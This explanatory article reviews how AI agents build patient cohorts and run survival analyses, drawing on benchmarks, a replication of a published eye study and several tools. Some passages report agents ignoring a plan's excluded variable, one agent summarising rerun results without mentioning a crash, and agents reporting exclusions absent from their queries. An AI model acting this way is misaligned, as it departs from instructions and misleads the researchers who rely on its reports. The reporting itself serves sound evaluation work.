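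Thirty-six Bayer users also worked with the system for ten weeks in the summer of 2026. Ziletti and colleagues found that the serious mistakes in that period all came from code that ran successfully and returned plausible numbers. Users often discovered a wrong table or unit because a count was zero, a match was nearly perfect or a total looked odd to a clinician. These signs help catch large errors, but they don't warn a clinician when a cohort is 8% too big.

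### Giving agents a hospital's own procedures

Experienced analysts avoid many schema errors because they know their hospital's conventions, such as which of several treatment tables to use. ProCARE, a system from Fan and colleagues, records the table links, unit of analysis and time anchors in a data profile before it writes any code. Li and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic tested which kind of written knowledge helps. Their system, VirtualTrialHarness, stores local conventions as short procedures, which might explain how to tell an administered drug from an ordered one or which date to use for an event. It takes the treatment groups and cut-offs from each study's protocol.

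Their test, VTBenchmark, has 24 protocols, one for each combination of four medical fields and six difficulties. The difficulties include tables with similar names, several identifiers for one patient, and events whose date differs from the date of documentation. Each protocol appears in four synthetic databases:

- a simple one with 32 tables and clear sources;
- one with 128 tables and competing sources, such as the order, authorisation and fulfilment of the same treatment;
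- one with 128 tables and competing dates and record versions;
- one with 1,024 tables, where the code needs a chain of joins to get from a treatment to a patient.

A correct program never needs more than six tables, so the difficulty is in choosing them.

The agent must produce five outputs: a list of patients with their treatment group and start date, a yes-or-no flag for each patient on each entry rule, the final list of eligible patients, the number of patients who meet each rule, and a running count of how many remain after each rule. All five must match the reference exactly, because two cohorts of the same size can contain different people. The same program must also give correct results on a copy of the database with different patient identifiers, which exposes any answer that depends on specific identifiers.

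After its first attempt, the agent receives a clarification that replaces one requirement, such as the source of the treatment data or the start date, and revises its program. This imitates a physician who sees a first draft and explains that "treated" should have meant that a dose was given, rather than ordered. Every agent gets the same clarification for a given task, and the main score is based on the revised program.

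Li and colleagues used the same harness and model (GPT-5.1) throughout and changed only the knowledge they supplied. They ran each protocol twice in each database, for 48 attempts per database.

| Knowledge supplied | Simple database | Three complex databases |
|---|---|---|
| Schema only | 33 of 48 | 0 of 144 |
| Data dictionary and source documents | 13 of 48 | 0 of 144 |
| Local procedures, found by keyword search | 45 of 48 | 87 of 144 |
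| Local procedures, selected by stage of work | 44 of 48 | 137 of 144 |

The data dictionary did not help because it describes what each column contains and which tables connect, but not whether this hospital's analysts use the order table or the fulfilment table to identify treatment. In the simple database, agents with the dictionary did worse than agents with the schema alone, perhaps because the extra, irrelevant text affected the model's choices.

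Both groups of agents with local procedures could use the same 12 documents, so the rise from 87 to 137 did not come from extra knowledge. With keyword search, the model wrote its own queries and received matching passages. With selection by stage, the harness supplied the rules for patient identity and treatment while the agent built the patient list, then the rules for time windows when the agent applied the entry criteria. The experiment does not separate the effect of better selection from that of shorter or better-ordered text. Having the procedures at all accounted for more of the improvement than how they were supplied.

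The clarification step also introduced errors. Across all four databases, it corrected 19 VirtualTrialHarness results but made 11 correct ones incorrect. With keyword search, correct results fell from 140 to 132 of 192. A user who corrects one requirement therefore has to recheck the whole cohort, including the parts that were right before.

### How far the Mayo Clinic result applies

In the 1,024-table database, Li and colleagues also compared VirtualTrialHarness with two existing systems that had access to the same procedures. VirtualTrialHarness produced correct code in 44 of 48 attempts. HealthFlow's code usually ran but was correct in only 1 of 48. Code from EmulatRx, a system for designing trials, ran in 23 attempts and was never correct. In the failures the team examined, HealthFlow and EmulatRx had linked patient identities wrongly or had not applied the clarified source.

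This comparison is weak evidence of how well HealthFlow and EmulatRx do the work their developers built them for, because the Mayo Clinic team adapted them itself and scored five outputs that VirtualTrialHarness is designed to produce. The comparison between kinds of knowledge is more convincing because everything else stayed the same.

The synthetic databases are another limitation. The four medical fields share a structure and differ mostly in their labels, so the 24 protocols are less varied than they sound. The team built the databases and wrote the procedures that explain them, so the rule needed for a task is guaranteed to exist and be correct. There is no score for human analysts who saw only the schema, so it is unclear how many of the 72 complex tasks anyone could have completed without the procedures.

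More realistic tests gave lower scores. In one, the agent had to find the right tables for 90 studies, which the team based on published papers and Mayo Clinic requests. GPT-5.1 found 49% of the expected tables without procedures and 64% with them. For 13 past requests at the clinic, the agent selected 27% of the analysts' tables without the procedures and 61% with them. The agent could not have fully matched the analysts' selections, because physicians had changed their requests while the analysts were working. VirtualTrialHarness also completed all eight tasks on MIMIC-IV, but the team had developed the MIMIC-IV procedures on those tasks.

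GPT-5.1 is also a 2025 model, and the team ran it with its reasoning turned off. A current model would probably work out more from the data, such as that one treatment table stops in 2019. It still could not work out a convention that the analysts know but have never written down. Someone has to write it down first and update it when the system changes. Li and colleagues point out that one wrong or outdated rule can affect several studies. An analyst's mistake usually damages only one study, but a mistake in a shared procedure would give every study the same error, and their agreement might then look like confirmation.

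### Does a common data model remove the problem?

If every hospital used the same tables, such as OMOP's, an agent would have to learn them only once. OMOP also makes some results more consistent. In *The impact of standardizing the definition of visits*, a shared definition of an inpatient visit narrowed the average gap in disease prevalence between two insurance databases from 12% to 1%, but the estimates became less consistent for 10% of conditions.

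Agents do not clearly make fewer mistakes on OMOP data than on data in the original schema. In the Bayer test, the fixed pipeline avoided the trap in 50% of questions on the original schema and 49% on OMOP. Most agents scored about the same on both or slightly worse on OMOP.

Accuracy also varies between databases that share the OMOP structure. *FastOMOP* reports that one agent system, on questions about a single drug, scored 0.95 on synthetic data, 0.80 on MIMIC-IV and 0.50 on the records of an English hospital trust. The trust's figure comes from only 30 questions, and the system did well there on other topics, scoring 0.94 on questions about a single condition. A good score on one OMOP database therefore does not guarantee a good score on another, although real hospital data is not harder for every type of question.

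Drug records are an example of what OMOP leaves open. *The Common Data Model*, Blacketer's chapter in the OMOP community's handbook, explains that all drug records go into one table, where a type field separates written prescriptions from pharmacy dispensings. An agent that ignores this field mixes the two. In a forum discussion, *Prescribed and Dispensed Drugs in the DRUG_EXPOSURE table*, one contributor argued for keeping every record even if the same drug then appears in two rows. That is a defensible way to preserve information, but it makes the row-counting error possible.

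The start date in the drug table has the same problem. Under the specification text in Vanderbilt's *Update drug_concept_id text*, it may be the date when a prescription starts, when the patient fills it, when staff administer the drug or when the doctor orders it. Two hospitals can therefore follow the standard correctly and still record the dates of different events in the same column. The people who convert the data also make assumptions. In *ETL* (short for "extract, transform, load", the usual name for such a conversion), the team that converted German insurance claims assumed that patients took the medication their doctors prescribed. An agent that has only the finished table will not see that assumption.

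Conversion can also lose or split records. *Transforming and evaluating electronic health record disease phenotyping algorithms* reports that when UK records were converted, only 54% of laboratory result events had a match in the standard vocabulary. About 62% of the drug codes in use had a match, but these covered 93% of drug records, so the loss fell mainly on rarely used products. In *Addressing Data Quality Challenges in Lung Cancer Data*, a cancer of the upper lobe of the lung received different OMOP codes depending on whether the hospital wrote C34.1 or C34.10, which mean the same thing, so a query for only one of those OMOP codes would have missed some of the patients.

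Even the period when a patient was under observation is partly a guess. Insurance data has enrolment dates, but for hospital records, Blacketer explains, the period often runs from the patient's first record to the last. The records don't show whether a patient moved away or stayed healthy after the last visit.

A common data model makes agents less likely to invent fields and lets many hospitals share one set of procedures. The meaning of a row still depends on how the hospital recorded the event and how someone converted the record. Agents would benefit from the conversion documents as well as the tables, though the Mayo Clinic results suggest that the documents help more if someone first turns them into instructions.

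### Letting the user correct the cohort

A user often notices a problem only on seeing a first version of the cohort. Chen, Serapio and colleagues (2026), in *CohortFlow*, built an agent that accepts corrections in plain language and changes only the affected rules. It keeps the cohort definition as a list of rules joined by "and" and "or". Suppose the request is for patients with type 2 diabetes or hypertension, and the user adds that patients must be under 40. The agent leaves the two existing rules alone and creates

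(diabetes or hypertension) and under 40

The brackets matter. "Diabetes or (hypertension and under 40)" has the same three rules but would let in diabetic patients of any age.

Chen and colleagues compared local changes with rewriting the whole definition after each correction. They used a small 8-billion-parameter model and 100 scenarios based on the entry criteria of real trials, with 126 corrections. Accuracy was practically the same, with an F1 score of 77.0% for local changes and 76.4% for rewriting. The F1 score combines the share of the agent's rules that were right with the share of the right rules that it found. Correcting a finished definition took 17 seconds with local changes and 49 seconds with rewriting.

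Leaving the other rules alone did not make the agent more accurate than a version that rewrote everything, and it may have made the logic worse. In the 35 cases where the two could be compared, the agent combined "and" and "or" correctly in 86% and the rewriting version in 94%, a difference that could be chance. The agent also rarely noticed when a correction was unclear. It asked for clarification on one of eight deliberately ambiguous corrections, while the rewriting version asked on four. A larger model would probably do better. The researchers wrote the corrections themselves, so the test does not show how well the system would handle clinicians' phrasing.

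This approach works best when the mistake is visible in the rules. A clinician who sees "potassium above 5.5" can change it to 6.0, and the agent recalculates that rule and whatever depends on it. A schema error may not be visible there. CohortFlow looks up medications by name in MIMIC-IV's prescriptions table, so the rule "received heparin" would select patients who were prescribed heparin, even if they never received it. The clinician would have no reason to change the rule because it looks correct.

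## Code that runs but departs from the analysis plan

An agent can write a sound analysis plan and then run code that does something else. For example, the plan might call for a Cox model adjusted for age and sex, but the code adjusts only for age. The software still fits a valid model and returns a believable hazard ratio with no error message.

To find a departure from the plan, somebody has to compare the plan with the code, since both may look fine on their own. Crashes and arithmetic errors can be found without the plan. If the code stops because the age column doesn't exist, the user knows at once, and if the software fits the right model but gets a coefficient wrong, a second program would expose the error. Comparing the code with the plan won't reveal a flaw in the plan itself. If the study should also have adjusted for kidney disease, code that follows the plan exactly will still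 give a misleading answer.

Silent errors are common in general data analysis. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran DS-STAR, an agent system that repeatedly checks its own work, on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. It scored zero on 580 of them. In 405 of those failures (70%), it returned a normal-looking but wrong result. It returned nothing on only 84 tasks. One task was to put two top-five rankings side by side. The code joined them without a rule for pairing the entries, so it paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other and produced a tidy table of 25 rows.

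How often this happens depends on the set-up. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) compares four set-ups on European statistics. In the worst, 46 of the 71 programs that ran gave a wrong answer, and in the best, 18 of 87 did. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) describes scripts by a small model, Ministral 3 14B, that ran without warnings and produced well-formed variables but contained errors. Only a cell-by-cell comparison with a correct dataset revealed the errors, and a real study doesn't have such a dataset.

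### Arithmetic is rarely the problem

Current models calculate standard statistics very accurately. In *Can large language models accurately compute descriptive statistics from structured datasets?*, Sebo and Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 two small public datasets and asked for counts, means, medians, quartiles and similar figures. Each model matched Stata on 576 of 624 items. The other 48 were quartiles, for which the models used a different but valid definition. For car prices, Stata gave quartiles of 4,195 and 6,342, and the models gave 4,220.25 and 6,332.25. When Sebo and Wang specified Stata's definition, the models reproduced its values exactly. The chat interfaces did not show whether the models had calculated the figures directly or run code in the background.

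In *SPSS 31.0 Versus GPT-5.5*, Strale, German and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5's results agreed almost completely with those of the statistical package SPSS on 13 procedures, including logistic regression and the Cox model, and that none of the small differences changed a conclusion. But the prompts named the procedure, the file and the variables, which left GPT-5.5 almost no analytic choices. In a real study, the agent also has to turn the analysis plan into a cohort and a formula for the statistical model.

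### A published eye study as a test

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, tested this with a study whose data and code are public. That study, *Insights From Survival Analyses During 12 Years of Anti-Vascular Endothelial Growth Factor* (Fu, Keenan and colleagues, 2020), followed 7,802 patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London who had a form of macular degeneration that doctors treat with injections into the eye. It measured vision by the number of letters a patient could read on a chart. Its three outcomes were the time until an eye reached 70 letters, how long it stayed at or above 70, and the time until it fell to 35 or fewer.

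Wu and colleagues used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in three modes. Chat is a conversation and does not run scripts by itself. Code writes files and runs R or Python on the user's computer. Cowork is the most autonomous and may choose its own programming language and strategy. The team combined each mode with three prompts:

- Prompt A supplied the data and a data dictionary and asked for two research questions.
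- Prompt B also supplied the definitions of the three outcomes. The agent had to write its own analysis plan and then carry it out.
- Prompt C supplied a plan that the investigators had written from the original paper's methods section, and the agent only had to carry it out.

Three repeats of each combination gave 27 runs. The agents never received the original paper or its code. Dun Jack Fu, who led the original study, is also an author of the new one. The person who did the original analysis confirmed the manual checks.

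The nine runs with prompt A produced 18 questions. Two graders rated them important (4.2 out of 5 on average) but only moderately novel (3.0). Some of the more original questions needed data that the file lacked, such as patients' socioeconomic status.

All nine plans written under prompt B specified suitable methods, Kaplan–Meier curves and a Cox model, but problems arose in the code. This table compares the runs with the reference analysis for the first outcome, reaching 70 letters. The hazard ratio is for starting vision. In the reference analysis, eyes that started with vision five letters better reached 70 letters at a 43% higher rate.

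| Runs | Eyes in the cohort | Injection count in the model? | Hazard ratio per five letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5,978 | No | 1.434 |
| Own plan, Chat | 5,794 in all three | No in one, yes in one | 1.44 in two; one crashed |
| Own plan, Code | 5,794 in all three | Yes | 1.44 in all three |
| Own plan, Cowork | 5,978; 5,978; 5,794 | No; yes; yes | 1.427; 1.329; 1.427 |
| Supplied plan, Chat | 5,978 in all three | Yes | 1.260; 1.219; 1.430 |
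| Supplied plan, Code | 5,978 in all three | Yes | 1.264; 1.436; 1.430 |
| Supplied plan, Cowork | 5,978; 5,809; failed | Yes; yes; failed | 1.433; 1.261; failed |

Only one of the 18 runs that had to produce an analysis matched the reference in all three columns. It was a Cowork run with the least specific plan of the nine.

### The 184 missing eyes

All six Chat and Code runs with prompt B, and one Cowork run, dropped the same 184 eyes, about 3% of the cohort. Wu and colleagues traced the loss in the Chat and Code runs to a strict inequality. For example, a filter of "follow-up > 0" drops every eye whose follow-up time is exactly zero, which "follow-up ≥ 0" would keep. They also list the omission of survival times tied at zero among the agents' errors, so the 184 eyes may be those with zero follow-up.

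Nothing else in the results pointed to a problem. Five of the six runs reported a hazard ratio of 1.075, which looks very different from the reference value of 1.434 but is for one letter instead of five. Effects in a Cox model multiply, so the conversion is

1.075⁵ = 1.44

and not 1 + 5 × 0.075, or 1.375. After conversion, the runs agree with the reference almost perfectly. If the missing eyes had no follow-up, this makes sense, because a patient whom nobody followed contributes practically nothing to a survival model. The loss would matter more in a table of patients' characteristics, or in a study where the dropped patients had early deaths.

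When Wu and colleagues asked the model about the study without giving it any files, it correctly gave the published cohort size of 5,978, possibly using a web search. The runs still reported 5,794, and nothing in the agents' workflow made them compare that count with the published one.

### A variable that the plan ruled out

The analysis plan supplied in prompt C fixed most of the cohort errors. Seven of the eight completed runs had exactly 5,978 eyes. Wu and colleagues write that all eight did, but their table lists 5,809 for one. All eight runs also departed from the plan in a new way, by including the number of injections in the Cox model, which was excluded in the plan with the reason given.

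Unlike age at the start of treatment, the number of injections grows during follow-up and depends partly on how the eye is doing, so adjusting for it can remove or distort part of the association between starting vision and later vision. In four of the eight runs, the hazard ratio was between 1.219 and 1.264. At 1.219, five extra letters of starting vision go with a 22% higher rate of reaching 70 letters, about half of the 43% in the reference.

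Wu and colleagues attribute these low values to the extra variable, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the other four runs also included it and got hazard ratios between 1.430 and 1.436. How each script built the variable or divided the follow-up must also have mattered. A reviewer who checked only the hazard ratio would have passed those four runs, although they broke the same instruction.

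Including the injection count departed from the written plan, but it was not clearly a medical mistake. Fu and colleagues reported a hazard ratio of 1.12 for injection number among their main results, so the original team did model it in some form. The plan explicitly excluded the variable, yet in a note to their table, Wu and colleagues describe it as a required variable that the agents failed to treat as changing over time. The plan may not have described the original analysis accurately.

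### Too many rows

To include a variable that changes over time, analysts split each patient's follow-up into intervals, with one row per interval. A patient who gets a second injection in month three has one row for the time before it and another for the time after. The reference analysis had 35,949 rows. One Cowork run, which used Python instead of R, produced 83,088, or 2.3 times as many.

That run also reported a concordance of 0.867, compared with 0.749 in the reference. Concordance is the share of patient pairs in which the model predicted a higher rate for the patient who had the event first, counting only pairs where it is known who that was. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

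Splitting follow-up into shorter intervals should not by itself change the concordance. If both halves of an interval carry the same values, a correct program still counts one patient at any given moment. The jump from 0.749 to 0.867 suggests that some of the code treated rows as separate eyes, an error similar to the laboratory join that raised the calculated mortality from 20% to 43%.

A small invented example shows how this could inflate the concordance. Eyes A, B and C reach 70 letters after one, two and three years, and the model ranks B first, then A, then C. It orders A and B wrongly but the other two pairs correctly, so the concordance is 2/3, or 0.67. If the code counts C three times because C has the longest follow-up and therefore the most rows, the model is right about six of seven pairs, and the concordance rises to 0.86.

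This error is easy to miss because it makes the model look better. An analyst who saw the concordance fall to 0.6 would probably look for a bug. The row count is a more useful check than the concordance if someone has estimated how many rows to expect.

### Why repeating the run doesn't expose a shared error

A natural precaution is to run the analysis several times and see whether the answers agree. This works for errors that an agent makes only some of the time. Suppose a share q of its runs contain a particular error, and all of those runs give the same wrong number. The chance that k runs disagree, and so reveal that something is wrong, is

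1 − qᵏ − (1 − q)ᵏ

Repeating an analysis is less likely to reveal an error that the agent makes consistently. With three runs, an error that occurs half the time causes the runs to disagree in 75% of cases. An error that occurs in 95% of runs does so in only 14% of cases, and one that occurs every time never does.

Someone who had used only Code mode would have got the same count, 5,794 eyes, in all three runs. A majority vote over all nine prompt B runs would also have given 5,794, by seven to two. The two runs that did not return 5,794 came from a different mode, so varying the set-up may be more informative than repeating it, though three runs per mode are too few to estimate how much more.

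The Kaplan–Meier results may contain another example. Across the runs, the median time to reach 70 letters was 2.03 to 2.04 years, the median time spent at or above 70 was 0.54 years, and the median time to fall to 35 was 8.65 to 8.66 years. Fu and colleagues published medians of 2.0, 1.1 and 8.7 years, so the first and third agree with the runs, but the second is about twice as long. The prompt may have defined the end of good vision differently from the published analysis, in which case no run made a mistake. Wu and colleagues take the consistency across runs as a sign that the agent can do this part of the analysis dependably, but consistency can't show whether the 0.54-year median is a mistake.

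Retrying can repair visible failures. In the test on European statistics, 14 of 20 failed programs became exactly correct when retried with a diagnosis of the fault, as did 10 of 15 given a fresh attempt without one. A silent error doesn't trigger a retry, because the program runs without failing.

### Why good plans didn't lead to good code

Wu and colleagues scored the nine plans from prompt B against a checklist based on the original paper's methods. The two highest-scoring plans led to some of the worst analyses. One specified that vision be modeled in steps of five letters, but the script treated it as categories and crashed. The agent corrected and reran the analysis, then summarized the new results without mentioning the crash. The other plan excluded the injection count, but the code included it and produced a hazard ratio of 1.329.

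Nine plans are too few to show that plan quality makes no difference. The relationship may also be weak because a detailed plan contains more instructions that the code can violate, and even a good plan can omit a detail that matters. For example, few statisticians would think to specify whether an inequality is strict.

Wu and colleagues suggest a deeper cause, that language models write prose and code through functionally distinct processes. They acknowledge other possible explanations, such as limits on how much text a model can take into account at once. Their results count against a strict version of the first idea, in which the plan has no influence on the code, because supplying explicit entry criteria fixed the cohort in seven of eight runs.

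A much larger experiment in software engineering also shows that plans influence code. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 runs of agents trying to fix bugs. The standard plan told agents to find the relevant files, reproduce the bug, patch it and check the patch. Agents fixed more bugs with this plan than with none. When the harness repeated the plan every five steps, agents departed from it less and fixed even more bugs. This fits an explanation based on attention, in which the plan has less influence as error messages and file contents accumulate after it, better than one based on separate processes.

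Liu and colleagues also found that agents fall back on routines from their training, and that adding sensible steps to the plan could make the results worse when those steps did not fit the routine. Something similar may have happened with the injection count. Analysts normally split follow-up into intervals to include a variable that changes over time, so most code that does this probably includes one. The plan specified the intervals without such a variable. Wu and colleagues make the related suggestion that models reproduce visible patterns more reliably than deliberate omissions.

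The evidence from bug fixing applies only partly here, because Liu and colleagues measured whether agents went through the phases of the work in the right order, not whether they kept a variable out of a formula. A direct test would be fairly inexpensive. Researchers could give some agents an exclusion ("leave out the injection count"), give others a complete list of permitted variables, and repeat the instruction for a third group just before they write the model. Wu and colleagues recommend explaining each exclusion in the plan, but the plan in prompt C already did that, and agents ignored it in all eight runs. Their other recommendation, to check the model formula line by line, has better support.

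A reviewer needs to see the query or formula the agent ran, because the agent's account of it may not match. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes cases in which an agent reports an exclusion that is missing from its query.

### Assumptions that nobody told the agent to check

The eye analysis would have been flawed even if the code had followed the plan exactly. When Wu and colleagues tested the reference models afterwards, several important variables, including starting vision, violated the Cox model's proportional hazards assumption, which requires hazard ratios to stay constant over time. If starting vision matters a great deal in the first year and little in the fifth, a single hazard ratio describes neither year well. The original code also did not account for the similarity between observations from the same patient.

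The agents had not seen the original code, but their models had the same faults. One agent mentioned the proportional hazards assumption in its text, but none tested it. None checked for collinearity, which occurs when two variables overlap so much that the model can't separate their effects. In this dataset, the choice of drug overlapped with the period in which the patient was treated.

In a later round, Wu and colleagues explicitly told the agents to run diagnostics and deal with any violations. They report success in 17 of 18 runs, but they describe those 17 runs as carrying out collinearity checks in the results section and proportional hazards tests in the discussion. An agent that checked only collinearity would not have found the problem with starting vision. The figure therefore supports the claim that agents usually run a diagnostic when told to, but doesn't establish which one.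 Two Code runs also changed their models to resolve the proportional hazards violations.

The practical answer is to write the diagnostics into the plan, together with what should happen if an assumption fails.

### From wrong output to confident text

The agents accurately copied numbers from their logs into their summaries in nearly every run, whether or not the numbers were correct. A clinician reviewed 17 longer write-ups for interpretation, clinical implications and agreement with the original paper. Eight were satisfactory throughout, seven had only minor problems and two had serious ones.

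One of the two reported that the choice of drug had a significant effect on whether patients reached 70 letters and concluded that aflibercept was superior, though the original study had found no such effect. The other came from the run with 83,088 rows, whose model for the second outcome had a hazard ratio in the wrong direction. It said that better starting vision was "paradoxically associated" with a shorter period of good vision. A human analyst who got that result would probably suspect the code first.

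A satisfactory write-up does not prove that the analysis was sound. Of the eight satisfactory write-ups, three came from runs that had lost 184 eyes and four from runs that had included the variable the supplied plan excluded. Only one came from the run that matched the reference on cohort, variables and hazard ratio.

### Checks while the code runs

A program can detect some silent errors. Yan and colleagues built RADAR, a harness that makes the agent declare the inputs and settings of each operation, then compares them with its existing record of the data. If the agent tries to join two tables without a rule for pairing their rows, RADAR rejects the operation and prompts the agent for one. If a query looks for "United States" in a column that contains only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects it and returns the actual values. RADAR rejects such a query only after listing every value in the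 column, because a value missing from a partial preview may appear further down.

RADAR produced 289 silent errors on 1,054 tasks, 29% fewer than the 405 DS-STAR produced on the same tasks with the same model. RADAR also left fewer tasks unanswered (24, compared with 84 for DS-STAR), so the reduction in silent errors did not come from answering fewer tasks.

Among the answers that the systems delivered, the share with a wrong transformation, such as a bad join, fell from 12.4% to 3.7%, but the share that used the wrong scope or selection fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A program can detect that a join has multiplied the rows without any information about the study, but it can't detect that "greater than" should have been "at least" unless somebody has specified which patients belong in the cohort. Checks of this kind might well have caught the 83,088 rows in the eye study, but they probably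 wouldn't have caught the missing eyes.

### Letting fixed software write the code

Another approach is to stop the agent from writing statistical code at all. Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI), the community that maintains OMOP, has a library of standard analysis packages called HADES. For example, one package compares two treatments, and another compares different periods in the same patient's life. A tool called Strategus reads a single specification file and runs the packages the study needs. A research team can send that file to any hospital with OMOP data, and the hospital can run the same analysis without changing the code.

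Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *From study design to executable code*, built a system called THESEUS on top of these tools. The work has three stages:

1. A language model reads a description of the study and fills in a structured form. It also explains how it interpreted each part of the text.
2. The researcher sees the old and new settings side by side and accepts or rejects each change.
3. Fixed rules turn the approved form into an R script for Strategus.

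The language model has no part in the third stage, so the same form always produces the same script. An agent can't write code for a different statistical model from the one in the plan. The researcher also has far less to review, because a wrong follow-up window appears as a setting on a form instead of a condition somewhere in several hundred lines of code.

The form's four fields are the calendar period of the study, the time at risk, the propensity score adjustment and the outcome model. The time at risk is the window in which events count, such as from the day after the first dose until a year later. A propensity score is a patient's estimated probability of receiving the treatment, and Ip and colleagues adjusted for it in their hydroxychloroquine study.

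Kim and colleagues tested eight language models on published descriptions of 30 studies, half of which had used OHDSI's tools. They compared the models' completed forms with answers they had prepared themselves. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the eight models for each study's main analysis.

| Field | 15 OHDSI studies | 15 other studies |
|---|---|---|
| Study period | 1.00 | 0.87–0.93 |
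| Time at risk | 0.73–0.93 | 0.53–0.93 |
| Propensity score adjustment | 0.93–1.00 | 0.93–1.00 |
| Outcome model | 1.00 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Average of the four | 0.93–0.97 | 0.82–0.95 |

One wrong field can spoil a study, so the average slightly overstates how good the forms are. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.95 on the studies from outside OHDSI, which means three of the 60 fields were wrong. Either 12 or 13 of the 15 forms were completely right, depending on whether two of those errors fell in the same study. The time at risk was the hardest field, and an error there changes which deaths or strokes the analysis counts.

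Descriptions that included sensitivity analyses were even harder. GPT-5.5 found 97% of the required settings in the OHDSI studies and 89% in the others, where it also added about one wrong setting for every two studies. Researchers are meant to catch such errors in the second stage, but Kim and colleagues did not test whether they do. They also selected the relevant passages from each paper by hand, so the models did not have to find them in a full article or work from a researcher's rough first idea. They scored only the forms, so the test gives no direct evidence that the resulting scripts are free of errors.

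THESEUS also covers only comparisons of two treatments that imitate a randomised trial and use a Cox, Poisson or logistic model. Kim and colleagues left out studies that needed anything else, including doubly robust methods, which combine a model of who gets treated with a model of the outcome. A hospital has to convert its records to OMOP before using THESEUS.

The form doesn't define the cohort. Kim and colleagues suggest combining THESEUS with separate tools that turn written entry criteria into OMOP queries. Until someone does so, an error like the strict inequality in the eye study could occur before THESEUS is used. The eye study would not have fitted the form anyway, because it was a study of what predicts good vision, not a comparison of two treatments.

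OHDSI is building a broader assistant, Study Agent, which now includes THESEUS. Boyce (2026) describes its safeguards in *Study Agent support for users of the OHDSI real-world evidence methods library*. The language model never receives individual patients' records, fixed software validates the settings, and the researcher has to confirm before the system writes anything. In June 2026, tests with users were still planned for the following six months.

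When a study needs custom code, someone still has to check the code's entry rules and model formula against the plan. Wu and colleagues propose a framework for that review.

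## Choosing what to adjust for and when follow-up starts

An agent that writes its own analysis plan has to choose which variables to adjust for and when follow-up starts. A mistake in either choice can make a useful drug look harmful or make a useless one appear to save lives, even if the code follows the plan exactly.

### Confounders, mediators and colliders

A confounder influences both who gets the treatment and who has the outcome. In hospital data it is often severity of illness, because doctors treat the sickest patients differently and the sickest patients die more often. Suppose 1,000 patients received a drug and 1,000 did not, and doctors gave it mainly to severe cases:

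| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 240 of 800 died (30%) | 80 of 200 died (40%) |
| Mild | 12 of 200 died (6%) | 64 of 800 died (8%) |
| All | 252 of 1,000 died (25.2%) | 144 of 1,000 died (14.4%) |

The drug lowers the risk of death by a quarter among both severe and mild cases, with risk ratios of 30/40 and 6/8, both equal to 0.75. The crude risk ratio is 25.2/14.4, or 1.75, so the drug appears to raise the risk by 75%. This happens because the treated group contains four times as many severe cases as the untreated group.

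To adjust for severity, an analyst can estimate the death rate among all 2,000 patients, half of them severe, with and without the drug. If everyone received the drug, 18% would die (the average of 30% and 6%), and if nobody did, 24% would (the average of 40% and 8%). The adjusted ratio is 18/24, or 0.75. Regression models do much the same for many variables at once. *Lost without a cause* explains that the goal is a comparison in which the untreated patients, if treated, would have had the same risk as the treated ones.

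A mediator lies on the path from the treatment to the outcome. Blood pressure drugs prevent strokes largely by lowering blood pressure, so an analyst who compares treated and untreated patients with the same blood pressure a year later removes much of the drug's effect from the estimate. Analysts should leave mediators out of the model when they want the treatment's total effect. Studies of how a drug works do adjust for mediators, but they need special methods.

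A collider is a variable that the treatment and the outcome both influence. Suppose a drug has no effect on infections, and 100 of 1,000 treated patients and 100 of 1,000 untreated patients get one. Every infected patient returns to hospital. So do 180 of the 900 uninfected treated patients, because of side effects, and 45 of the 900 uninfected untreated patients, for other reasons. Among the patients who return, 100 of 280 treated patients (36%) have an infection, compared with 100 of 145 untreated ones (69%), so an analysis of only these patients would wrongly suggest that the drug roughly halves the risk.

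An analysis should not adjust for such a collider or use it to select patients. An agent can easily make the selection mistake without adding the collider to the model formula. For example, if it keeps only patients who have a second admission or a follow-up blood test, it has selected on something that both the drug and the illness may have influenced.

Researchers often draw their assumptions as a causal diagram, or directed acyclic graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effects and no chain of arrows that leads back to its starting point. Software can then apply fixed rules to determine which sets of variables would remove the confounding. Drawing the diagram correctly is the difficult part. A missing arrow matters as much as a drawn one, because leaving it out means assuming that one variable has no direct effect on another.

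A variable's place in the diagram can depend on when it was measured. Doctors prescribe statins to people with high cholesterol, and high cholesterol causes heart disease, so cholesterol before treatment is a confounder. Statins then lower cholesterol, so cholesterol after treatment is a mediator. Both values may be in the same column of a laboratory table, and an agent that takes the patient's latest or average result could adjust for the wrong one.

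### When follow-up starts

In a randomised trial, patients become eligible, are assigned a treatment and start follow-up at almost the same time. An observational study has to recreate this alignment. *Target Trial Emulation with the R Package TTE* (2026) states that eligibility, treatment assignment and time zero (the start of follow-up) must all refer to the same treatment decision.

Immortal time bias can occur when an analyst breaks this rule. "Immortal time" is a period in which patients in one group could not have died, because they had to survive it to join the group. Suppose 1,000 patients enter hospital and 100 die in the first week. On day 7, 450 of the 900 survivors start a drug that does nothing, and the other 450 do not. Later, 45 patients (10%) die in each group.

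If an analyst counts from admission and groups patients by whether they ever received the drug, the treated group has 45 deaths among 450 patients, or 10%. The untreated group includes the other 450 patients who survived the first week and the 100 who died during it, so it has 145 deaths among 550 patients, or 26%. The useless drug appears to cut mortality by more than half. Counting from day 7 gives 45 deaths among 450 patients in each group.

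All 100 early deaths were counted in the "no treatment" group, although some of these patients would have received the drug if they had lived. *Partitioning Time in Target Trial Emulation* (2026) calls this misclassification of treatment by early death. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes another version of the problem, in which treated patients enter the study when they start treatment and untreated patients enter at diagnosis.

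The faulty analysis is also the easiest one to program. A query that gives each patient one row and a yes-or-no column for "received the drug during the stay" groups patients by what happened after follow-up started. The cohort contains the right people and every dose is real, so checks on tables and joins won't find the error.

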